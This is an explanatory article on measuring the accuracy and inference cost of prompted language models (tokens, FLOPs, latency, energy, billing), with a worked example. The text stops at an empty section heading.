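# Measuring the inference cost and accuracy of prompted language models

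## What is being compared: a model, a prompt and the cost of one query

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and continues it. People ask it questions by writing a prompt, which is the text for the model to continue. A prompt can contain the question alone, or add worked examples, documents that may hold the answer, or an instruction to reason first. The choice of prompt affects how often the answer is right. It also affects what the answer costs, because running a trained model, which engineers call inference, uses hardware, electricity and time for every piece of text the model processes. Comparing two models, or two ways of prompting one model, therefore requires looking at both accuracy and cost, since higher accuracy often comes at a higher cost.

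### Tokens, parameters and a single query

Before a model processes a text, a small program splits it into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. In English, a token averages roughly four characters. In *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025) estimate token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. By that rule, a 200-token question is about 800 characters long, or a fair-sized paragraph.

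Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. To process a token, the model combines a numerical representation of it with these parameters through many multiplications and additions, so a model with more parameters generally does more work per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of GPT-3 models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a deployed model does not learn in the ordinary machine-learning sense while it generates text. Examples or documents in a prompt therefore help only with the query they accompany, and the user has to supply them again with the next one, which adds to its cost.

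A query runs in two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt, whose length is the number of input tokens. It then computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. The tokens that it adds are the output tokens. Each of them requires a complete pass through the model, so the cost of writing grows in proportion to the length of the output, according to *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026). An answer of 50 tokens takes about fifty passes and an answer of 2,000 tokens about two thousand. (Counting the arithmetic operations in a pass, known as FLOPs, is a job for the next section.)

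Users can often control how the model picks each token by setting a "temperature". At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different answers.

### Four kinds of prompt

A zero-shot prompt contains the task and no worked examples. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with the instruction "Translate English to French:", followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow, after which the model should write the French word. A few-shot prompt adds solved cases between the instruction and the word to translate, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest GPT-3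 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

The benefit of examples is less clear for newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to models of several generations, always with an instruction to reason step by step, and varied the examples. Older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B solved more problems with examples. Stronger ones such as the Qwen2.5 series did not, and the examples mainly put their answers into the form that the marking program expected. A user who sends eight examples with every query to such a model, on a similar task, may be paying for a longer prompt that mostly affects the answer's format.

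A context-augmented prompt adds reference text to the question. For example, software might search a company's manuals for passages that resemble a customer's question and paste the three best matches in front of it. Like worked examples, this text lengthens the input, but it supplies facts the model may lack instead of showing the model how to answer.

Reason-first prompts lengthen the output instead. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote few-shot examples whose answers spelled out the intermediate steps, and the models then wrote out steps of their own. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and just added the sentence "Let's think step by step". With a GPT-3-family model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems,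 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples without reasoning reached only 15.6% on the same problems, and eight with reasoning reached 48.7%, so most of the gain came from the written steps. On a set of common-sense questions, however, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The zero-shot method also took two calls to the model per question, one to produce the reasoning and another, with the reasoning pasted into the prompt, to get the final answer.

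Those models date from 2022. Many current models reason before answering without any such sentence, and the user controls the amount with a setting. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. The model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI hides from the user and bills as output. Some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reject a request to turn reasoning off, so even a bare prompt may produce many billed reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for an earlier generation of reasoning models, advises against adding "think step by step", since the models already do it, and recommends trying a zero-shot prompt before a few-shot one.

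### Accuracy, and what it is a property of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share of them that the model gets right. A model that answers 780 out of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 78%. Marking the answers is harder than calculating the score, because a model writes free text and a program has to find the answer in it. Kojima and colleagues took the first piece of text that had the right format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. They also tried two wordings of the phrase that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the zero-shot score was 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with the other. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the lower score can hardly reflect what the model knew.

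Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in widely used evaluation software. The software took the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem, even when the prompt had told the model to put its answer in a marked box elsewhere. After they corrected this, prompts without examples did at least as well as prompts with eight examples in most of their tests, so the scoring error had caused part of the apparent benefit of few-shot prompting.

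A benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, including the standard zero-shot prompt of HELM, a public evaluation framework. Using each model's best prompt instead of the standard one raised accuracy by about six points on average and changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

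In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 64.7% under the standard prompt and Qwen3 with 4 billion scored 44.9%. With the best prompt for each, they scored 68.5% and 68.6%. Changing only the prompts closed a gap of about twenty points, and the remaining difference is well within the margins of error, which are about three points either way. Any claim about which model is better on this exam therefore needs to specify how each was prompted.

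An evaluation should measure the accuracy and cost of a configuration, which is one model with one prompt and one set of generation settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum output length. "Prompt" here means the fixed instructions and examples that surround each new question. The same metrics should apply whether two configurations differ in the model or in the prompt.

### What accuracy leaves out

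In *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of prompting on ten models and recorded the tokens used as well as the scores. On GSM8K, a plain prompt gave 86% accuracy with an average of 218 tokens per question, input and output together. A reason-first prompt gave 89% with 257 tokens. Self-consistency, which has the model reason through the question several times and takes the most common answer, gave the highest accuracy, 95%, with 773 tokens. It had the highest accuracy on all four datasets but also used the most tokens on each, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

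The improvement gained from extra tokens varies a great deal with the task. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026), worked examples with reasoning raised accuracy on questions about charts from 69.8% to 77.0%, but made responses 2.5 to 3 times as long. Examples alone reached 72.3% and cost about 30% more. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), where language models wrote explanations of other systems' predictions, self-consistency used seven times as many tokens as a zero-shot prompt and raised the average quality rating from 4.12 to 4.21. Ratings and accuracy are on different scales, so the two gains can't be compared directly, but few people would think the second worth seven times the tokens. Some might if a poor explanation could do serious harm, so the value of an improvement also depends on how much a mistake would hurt the user.

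METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, suggests that a raw score is enough if the evaluator has allowed a reasonable amount of spending and further spending barely changes the score. If more spending keeps raising the score, the metric has to take the spending into account.

Application builders and model developers use such metrics for different purposes. A builder has to choose a configuration and pay each time it runs, perhaps a million times a day, while a model developer wants to know whether a change in architecture or training data improved accuracy. *AI Agents That Matter*, a critique of evaluation practice by researchers at Princeton University, distinguishes these purposes. For builders, it recommends measuring cost in dollars, since proxies such as the number of parameters can mislead.

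A researcher with a new prompting method has to show that any gain comes from the idea and not merely from using more tokens. Sypherd and colleagues complain that the field has judged new methods mainly by accuracy and treated token counts as an afterthought. In their own tests, voting over ten reasoned answers used about 29 times as many tokens as asking the bare question. The Princeton researchers found that calling a model several times could beat elaborate agent designs on a programming benchmark, at much lower cost. A method that uses ten times as many tokens as another should at least have to outperform ten attempts with the other.

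Safety evaluators have nearly the opposite worry, that they will spend too little. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack on a small token budget, it may have failed only because the budget ran out. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example from long agent runs, in which a model works through a task in many steps. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks that take around four hours, with the same reliability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that both large and small budgets matter, because large ones indicate what well-funded attackers could do and small ones indicate what everyone else could do. Safety evaluators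 can hardly interpret a single score unless the budget is reported with it.

### A worked example

The example below applies all the metrics to one small set of numbers to show how they behave. The numbers are invented to make the calculations easy and do not describe any actual product.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each, and two models are available. The small model has 8 billion parameters, and its provider charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. The large model has 80 billion parameters and costs $5 and $20. A developer tries five configurations and records the average tokens per question and the accuracy:

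| Configuration | Input tokens | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | 200 | 50 | 60% |
| Small, eight examples | 1,800 | 50 | 70% |
| Small, with reasoning | 200 | 2,000 | 78% |
| Large, zero-shot | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Large, eight examples | 1,800 | 50 | 84% |

Each worked example adds 200 tokens to the input, the assumed length of a question with its short answer, so eight examples add 1,600. The 2,000 output tokens of the reasoning configuration include the reasoning. The table excludes the few tokens in the instructions.

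The large model with eight examples is the most accurate, and the small model never matches the large one. With reasoning, though, the small model comes within two points of the large model's zero-shot score. Its price per token is a tenth of the large model's, but it writes forty times as many tokens, and neither ratio alone determines which is cheaper to run.

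## Counting tokens and arithmetic operations

The simplest measure of a query's inference cost is its total number of input and output tokens. Counting them doesn't require knowing the model's hardware or parameter count. In the worked example, the five configurations use 250, 1,850, 2,200, 250 and 1,850 tokens per query. The count works well for comparing similar prompts on one model. For example, a prompt with four examples takes less compute than the same prompt with eight. The count becomes unreliable when configurations differ in output length, in how much of the output the user can see, or in how the model splits text into tokens.

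### What a token count leaves out

A token count gives input and output tokens equal weight, although a model can process a whole prompt at once and has to generate its answer one token at a time. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Token-as-a-Utility* that, for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, an output token costs about 285 times as much as an input token if the card is serving one query, and about 13 times as much if it is serving 70 together. In the worked example, the small model uses only slightly more tokens with reasoning than with eight examples, but it generates 2,000 output tokens with reasoning and 50 with the examples. Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that output made up 2.7% of the tokens in a set of coding-agent runs and 51.1% of the bill.

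Providers often hide reasoning tokens, so counting the text of an answer can miss most of the output. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on queries that require calling a software tool. GPT-5-nano wrote an average of 272 output tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. It was among the most concise of the eight if only the 66 visible tokens are counted. Sypherd and colleagues estimate tokens by dividing visible characters by four, which would miss the hidden reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to use the provider's reported count, though Aun and colleagues note that customers find inflated counts hard to detect.

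Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in their own training text, so the same passage gives different counts for different models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed between the highest and lowest tokenizers by roughly 20 to 50% on essays, code, web pages and most other material, and by 100% on digits and emoji. The popular rule that a token is about three quarters of a word was also inaccurate. DeepSeek's and Mistral's tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token on the 10,000 most common English words, and the averages were between 0.35 and 0.45 on words drawn at random from a dictionary.

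Token counts differ more between tokenizers in other languages than in English. Aun and colleagues ran 16 tokenizers on the same sentences in 18 languages. The highest count was 1.22 times the lowest for English, but more than five times the lowest for Tamil and Khmer. A single model can also write the same string with different numbers of tokens on different runs, mostly in languages other than English, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025).

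In the tool-calling tests, Qwen-3.5-9B used 2.0 times as many input tokens as the GPT models for the same queries. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its tokenizer. But Aun and colleagues found that token counts differed by a factor of at most 1.21 for English or for programming languages, so some of the gap may come from how each provider formats the tool descriptions in the model's input.

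One remedy is to convert every count into the tokens of a single reference tokenizer, as Roberts and colleagues do when they compare how much text different models can take in. This works well for comparing lengths of text but poorly for comparing inference costs, because each model has to process the tokens its own tokenizer produces. If Qwen's tokenizer splits a text into twice as many tokens as another model's does, Qwen has to process twice as many, and converting the counts removes that difference from the comparison.

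A bigger problem is that a token count doesn't reflect the model's size. The small and large models both use 250 tokens in their zero-shot configurations, though the large one has ten times as many parameters.

### Two operations per parameter per token

Counting FLOPs, or floating-point operations, brings in the size of the model. These are the individual multiplications and additions that the model performs. (FLOP/s, which looks confusingly similar, is a speed: operations per second.)

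Most of a model's parameters are in large tables called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each matrix turns one such list into another. To compute one number in the new list, the model multiplies every number in the old list by a weight from the matrix and adds up the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a matrix that turns three numbers into two has six weights and needs about twelve operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their study of how performance grows with size. They excluded the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers from N because the relationship between size and performance was cleaner without it.

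The model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in what engineers call the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process them again for each new token. The cost of a whole query is then roughly:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × (input tokens + output tokens)

For the small model with eight examples, this is 2 × 8 billion × 1,850, or about 30 trillion. The five configurations compare as follows:

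| Configuration | Tokens per query | FLOPs per query (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | 250 | 4 |
| Small, eight examples | 1,850 | 30 |
| Small, with reasoning | 2,200 | 35 |
| Large, zero-shot | 250 | 40 |
| Large, eight examples | 1,850 | 296 |

The small model with reasoning uses almost nine times as many tokens as the large model without it, but slightly fewer FLOPs. Adding eight examples to the prompt adds 256 trillion operations for the large model and raises its accuracy by four points, while for the small model it adds 26 trillion operations and raises accuracy by ten points.

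### When attention stops being negligible

The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. These comparisons use no weights of their own, so the parameter count does not reflect them, and they require more operations as the text grows.

Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, in *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, work out the cost for a standard model with l layers and width h, where the width is the length of the list that represents each token. Such a model has about 12h²l parameters, so the basic rule gives 24h²l operations per token. A token with i others before it needs 4ihl more: in each layer, 2ih operations to score the earlier tokens for relevance and 2ih to add them up, weighted by those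 scores. The total is

24h²l × (1 + i/6h)

so attention costs as much as everything else once the text reaches 6h tokens. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, which puts this point at 73,728 tokens. At its limit of 2,048 tokens, attention added only about 3%. A model of width 4,096, which is typical for 7 or 8 billion parameters, gets there at 24,576 tokens.

Tokens near the beginning of a text have few others before them. Averaged over the whole text, the extra cost is therefore half that of the last token, a halving that *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, includes in its own derivation. The table gives the extra work for reading an entire prompt:

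| Prompt length | Added by attention, width 4,096 | Added by attention, width 12,288 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,000 tokens | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 20% | 7% |
| 50,000 tokens | 102% | 34% |
| 100,000 tokens | 203% | 68% |

Attention makes little difference in the worked example, where the longest query has 2,200 tokens. But if the developer pasted 50,000 tokens of manuals into the small model's prompt, the basic rule would give about half the true FLOPs.

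Published formulas count this term differently. For a prompt of p tokens, Narayanan and colleagues skip the halving and get 4p²hl, while the derivation in *CWM* gives 2p²hl. Aun and colleagues count one multiplication and addition per pair of tokens where *CWM* counts two, so they get p²hl. A FLOP count for a very long prompt is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Some models also have layers that attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. In those layers, the compute per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window, so the percentages in the table would be too high for such models.

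### Arithmetic limits reading, memory traffic limits writing

Two queries with the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time, because a processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can use them. When it reads a prompt of 1,800 tokens, it can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 1,800, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. When it generates output, it has to fetch all the weights again for each token, so it spends most of the time waiting for data.

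Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one processor working with short texts. The time to write one token is the larger of two quantities:

- fetching the weights: bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed
- doing the arithmetic: 2 × parameters × queries served together ÷ arithmetic speed

It is the larger of them and not the sum, because the processor can fetch and calculate at the same time.

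Suppose the small model stores each parameter in two bytes and runs on a processor that fetches 4 trillion bytes and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second. Fetching the weights takes 4 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. When the processor writes for a single user, it fetches the weights again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Reading 1,800 tokens takes about 29 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the processor needs to fetch the weights only once.

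On this processor, the small model with eight examples would take about 0.23 seconds per query, nearly all of it spent writing the 50-token answer. With reasoning, it would take about 8 seconds. The reasoning configuration needs 19% more FLOPs but would take 35 times as long.

Providers narrow this gap by serving many queries together in a batch. After fetching a weight, the processor can use it to write the next token of every answer in the batch. In the example, fetching and arithmetic take equally long with 250 queries, so adding more would no longer reduce the processor time per token. Long texts weaken the effect because the processor also has to read a separate key-value cache for each query. This is largely why, in the calculation by Aun and colleagues, an output token still costs 13 times as much as an input token with 70 queries on the card.

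They also prove that no fixed charge per query can reflect this cost exactly. Let W be the amount of data in the weights and K the amount in one query's cache. To generate one token for each of n queries in one batch, the processor reads W + nK. If it serves them one at a time, it reads n(W + K). A meter that charges each query the same amount regardless of what else is running gives the same total in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Converting tokens or FLOPs to processor time therefore requires assuming a batch size.

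### Total and active parameters

The calculations so far assume that every token uses every parameter, which is not true of mixture-of-experts models. Some layers in these models consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component routes each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, an example in the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. The FLOPs rule applies to the active parameters and gives 26 billion operations per token, compared with 94 billion for an ordinary, or "dense", model of the same total size.

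All 47 billion parameters still have to be in memory, since the next token may use any of the experts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active ones, with the dense Qwen3-4B. On 256 GSM8K problems, their accuracy was 93.75% and 92.58%, a difference of three questions. The mixture-of-experts model processed 4,618 tokens per second to the dense model's 12,767 and took up about 70 gigabytes of memory to the dense model's 17, even though by the FLOPs rule it needs fewer operations per token, 6 billion against 8 billion.

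Part of the explanation is that batches help these models less. Aun and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts for each token. The processor read 4.1 gigabytes of weights per step with one query and 13.2 gigabytes with 64, because different tokens used different experts. A dense model would read the same weights in both cases. *The qs Inequality* (2026) describes a second disadvantage. The unused experts fill memory that could have held the caches of more queries, so the batches have to be smaller.

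Some of the saving remains. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026), the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE generated 114.5 tokens per second on an Apple M2, compared with 59.9 for the dense Gemma-2-2B, though its model file was about 2.5 times as large. It was slower than Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest dense model in the test. The active parameter count is the right number for calculating FLOPs, but it is a poor guide to memory use and only a rough guide to speed.

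### The Efficiency Misnomer

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google had already made a general argument of this kind in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021). They observed that researchers usually reported one measure of cost and assumed that the others would agree with it. Language researchers tended to report parameters, and computer-vision researchers FLOPs. They showed that parameters, FLOPs and speed can rank the same models differently, so researchers could make a model look efficient, perhaps unintentionally, by reporting only the favourable measure.

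Their clearest numbers come from an image model that cuts pictures into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model has 86.5 million parameters, needs 78.5 billion FLOPs per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has more parameters, 95.3 million, but needs only 0.93 billion FLOPs and 0.11 milliseconds, because it processes far fewer patches. Among language models, the Universal Transformer looks efficient by parameters but not by FLOPs, because it uses the same weights in every layer and reusing a weight takes as much arithmetic as using a new one. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, shows the opposite pattern.

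FLOPs also don't fully determine speed. A model with many narrow layers may need the same FLOPs as one with a few wide layers and still run more slowly, because its layers must run one after another. EfficientNets, a family of image models, were very accurate for a given number of FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed. EfficientNets came from a search for architectures with low FLOPs, so it's not surprising that they did best on that measure.

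Speed is not a neutral measure either, because it depends on the hardware and on how well engineers wrote the software. Dehghani and colleagues recommended reporting all the available measures and considered parameter count the most misleading. They conceded that the measures mostly agree within one family of models, so one may be enough.

Recent work on language models largely supports them. *MobileLLM-Flash* (2026) timed 100 model designs on a phone and calculated how well other measures predicted the order of their speeds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Parameters scored 0.40 and FLOPs between 0.46 and 0.55, which means FLOPs would put two randomly chosen designs in the right order about three times out of four. *Bolmo* (2025), which describes models that read individual bytes instead of tokens, recommends choosing between designs mainly by measured running time.

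*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found no correlation between FLOPs and energy use when models looked for duplicated code, but a positive one when they looked for security flaws. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the FLOP figures were upper bounds, and the models may have performed far fewer operations on the easier task. A count based on the actual length of each input might have matched energy use more closely.

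By contrast, *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) found that estimated FLOPs closely tracked measured FLOPs for language models that sort search results, and that running time rose with FLOPs. But the timings compare different workloads on the same model, where Dehghani and colleagues would also expect FLOPs and running time to agree.

Their concession is slightly too broad for prompted language models. In the worked example, the small model's few-shot and reasoning configurations share every parameter and differ by only 19% in FLOPs, yet one takes 35 times as long as the other when the processor serves a single user. FLOPs are a fair guide to relative running time when the configurations also have similar ratios of input to output tokens.

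## From computation to time, energy and money

A user can't work out from a FLOP count alone how long an answer will take or what it will cost. Latency is the time between sending a query and receiving the complete answer, although some benchmarks measure only until the first token. Throughput is the amount of text a system processes per second across all its users. Energy per query is the electricity the hardware uses to answer one query, and dollars per query is what the user pays for that answer.

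Latency, throughput, energy and price all depend on the model and on the length of the prompt and the answer, but also on conditions that an evaluator may not know. The first three vary with the hardware, the software that runs the model and the number of queries in a batch. Latency also rises when a provider is busy. The price includes the provider's margin, so two providers may charge different amounts for the same model on the same hardware.

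### Latency and throughput

Batching affects latency and throughput differently. On the processor assumed earlier, the small model takes 4 milliseconds to write a token for a single user, or 250 tokens per second. If the texts are short, each user in a batch of 250 queries still gets a token every 4 milliseconds, and throughput rises to 62,500 tokens per second. With 500 queries, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so each user waits 8 milliseconds per token and throughput stays at 62,500 tokens per second.

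Most users reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send queries to the provider's machines. They can time the response, but they can't see the batch size or the hardware, and other customers' queries may slow theirs down. In tests by Narayanan and colleagues, heavy load made some providers' responses take up to twice as long. A slow response may therefore be due to a large model, old processors or heavy load.

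### Idealized runtime

Narayanan and colleagues proposed a measure that removes these differences. Idealized runtime is an estimate of how long a model would take to answer a query on standard hardware with standard software, with no other queries running. It follows the two stages of a query:

runtime ≈ time to read the prompt + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

The formula subtracts one because the first output token comes out of the reading stage. To find the two times for a particular model, the researchers went through these steps:

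1. They chose NVIDIA's A100 processors and Megatron, a program for running large models, as the standard.
2. They built a copy of the model with the published number of layers and width, but with random weights. The copy writes nonsense at the same speed as the original.
3. They loaded it onto the smallest number of processors that could hold it, which was 8 for the largest GPT-3 and 24 for a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA.
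4. They timed it on prompts of many lengths with an output of one token, which gives the reading time.
5. They timed it with outputs of up to 64 tokens and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the time per output token.

The straight line fitted almost perfectly for every model. The timing took less than two hours for most models, and the researchers could then estimate the runtime of a whole benchmark from its token counts alone. The formula is meant for texts below about 10,000 tokens, because beyond that length attention makes each extra token slower to process than the last.

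Comparing models by runtime alone favours those that run on many processors. Narayanan and colleagues therefore multiply runtime by the number of processors and the rental price of each to get an idealized dollar cost. For example, a query that takes 2 seconds on eight processors, each rented at $2 an hour, costs about 0.9 cents. Replacing the rental price with each processor's power draw gives the idealized energy use.

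They also fitted the formula to timings from the providers' own APIs, keeping only the fastest of several trials at each length. This "denoised runtime" is an estimate of how fast the service runs when other customers aren't slowing it down.

### What it showed about the models of 2022

The researchers compared ten models from 2022, with 6 billion to 530 billion parameters, on four tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering college chemistry questions. When speed was measured by raw response time, no other model was both faster and more accurate than OpenAI's davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on any task. When it was measured by idealized runtime, at least one other model was both faster and more accurate than davinci on every task. Davinci's apparent efficiency came from the way OpenAI served it, perhaps with better software or a compressed version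 of the model.

Load could also hide the effect of model size. AI21 Labs' 17-billion-parameter model often responded more slowly than its 178-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model's response times fluctuated more. Narayanan and colleagues recommend raw runtime for people building applications on such a service, since the actual delay matters to them. But a researcher who wanted to know how a tenfold increase in parameters affects runtime would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

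The results also support Dehghani and colleagues' warning about FLOPs. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, sometimes had a lower idealized cost than the 100-billion-parameter YaLM, even though it needed more FLOPs and twice as many processors. BLOOM's designers had searched for an architecture that ran fast for its number of FLOPs.

Outsiders can't compute idealized runtime for most leading models today, because the calculation requires the number of layers and the width, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the architectures of their best models secret. Narayanan and colleagues had to leave out ChatGPT for this reason. Outsiders can still estimate denoised runtime from response times and token counts, but the estimate reflects the provider's service as well as the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can directly time a model whose weights are downloadable. The original formula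 for idealized runtime would need changes for many of these models, because Narayanan and colleagues designed it for dense models and many recent ones are mixtures of experts.

### Energy per query

Energy is power multiplied by time. *WattGPU* (2026) calculates the energy for each output token as the processor's average power draw times the average interval between tokens. A joule is one watt for one second, so a processor that draws 124 watts and generates 68 tokens per second uses about 1.8 joules per token.

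Those figures come from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering, which *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tested on consumer hardware. The model used 3,590 joules per prompt, or about one watt-hour, while an older Qwen model with half a billion parameters used 98.6 joules. The paper attributes this 36-fold difference to reasoning, but reasoning can explain only part of it. The larger model generated less than four times as many tokens per prompt, about 1,970 compared with about 515. It also used more than nine times as much energy per token, roughly as expected from a model with eight times as many parameters.

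Data centres use much less energy per token than these measurements suggest, because they serve queries in batches. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured the energy use of a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre processor. Raising the batch size from 1 query to 64 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47, depending on the model. A larger batch makes the processor draw more power, but power typically grows much less than throughput (*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks*, 2026). The H100 also draws about 69 watts when idle, and a larger batch spreads this over more tokens.

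This effect is so large that a fair comparison of two prompts' energy use requires the same batch size for both. Suppose the processor in the worked example draws 500 watts. Serving one query at a time, it would use about 100 joules for a zero-shot answer from the small model and 4,000 joules for an answer with reasoning. If a batch of 64 cut the energy per query 45-fold, the reasoning query would use about 90 joules, less than the zero-shot query served alone.

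Researchers disagree about whether to report energy per token or per query. *WattGPU* recommends energy per token, arguing that it doesn't depend on the length of the prompt or the answer. But *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that the two measures can move in opposite directions on H100 and H200 processors. A longer output can lower the energy per token, because it spreads fixed energy over more tokens, while raising the energy per query. Energy per query is the better measure for comparing prompts, because a prompt that makes the model write ten times as much could look more efficient per token.

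Many measurements also cover only the processor that runs the model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that these processors account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's energy. Google found that serving its own models took about 1.7 times the energy of the active processors once it included host computers, idle machines and other overhead, which puts the processors' share at about 59%. A processor-only figure must therefore be increased by well over half to cover the whole service. Customers of closed models can't measure this energy themselves because they have no access to the provider's hardware.

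### The billing formula

The bill is the easiest cost for a customer to calculate. Providers publish one price for input tokens and another for output tokens, and the cost of a query is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning tokens count as output, even when the provider hides them. On October 6, 2026, the models tested in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) cost between $0.06 and $10 per million input tokens and between $0.40 and $50 per million output tokens. If the provider discounts prompt caching, the formula gives an upper limit on the cost.

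In the worked example, a million input and output tokens cost $0.50 and $2 on the small model, and $5 and $20 on the large one. For 1,000 queries, the bills are:

| Configuration | Input | Output | Total per 1,000 queries | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | 60% |
| Small, eight examples | $0.90 | $0.10 | $1.00 | 70% |
| Small, with reasoning | $0.10 | $4.00 | $4.10 | 78% |
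| Large, zero-shot | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 80% |
| Large, eight examples | $9.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 | 84% |

The small model with reasoning is slightly less accurate than the large model without it. It also costs about twice as much, even though its price per token is a tenth as high, but it uses slightly fewer FLOPs. The models rank differently on cost and FLOPs because the FLOPs rule counts all tokens equally, while the provider charges four times as much for output as for input, and nearly all of the small model's tokens are output. The small model would cost the same as the large one if its output were cut from 2,000 tokens to 950.

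Providers have reason to charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, since generating text uses a processor less efficiently than processing a prompt. But they don't have to set prices according to their costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of the market for tokens, compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, offered at $0.55 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's o1, which was $15 at the time. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power and not cost, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive.

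The argument is suggestive but incomplete. DeepSeek may have had lower costs, because its mixture-of-experts design uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's design for comparison. DeepSeek could also have accepted a loss to win customers. Still, a 27-fold price difference between competing products shows that price may be a poor guide to the computation used.

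### When the cheaper model costs more

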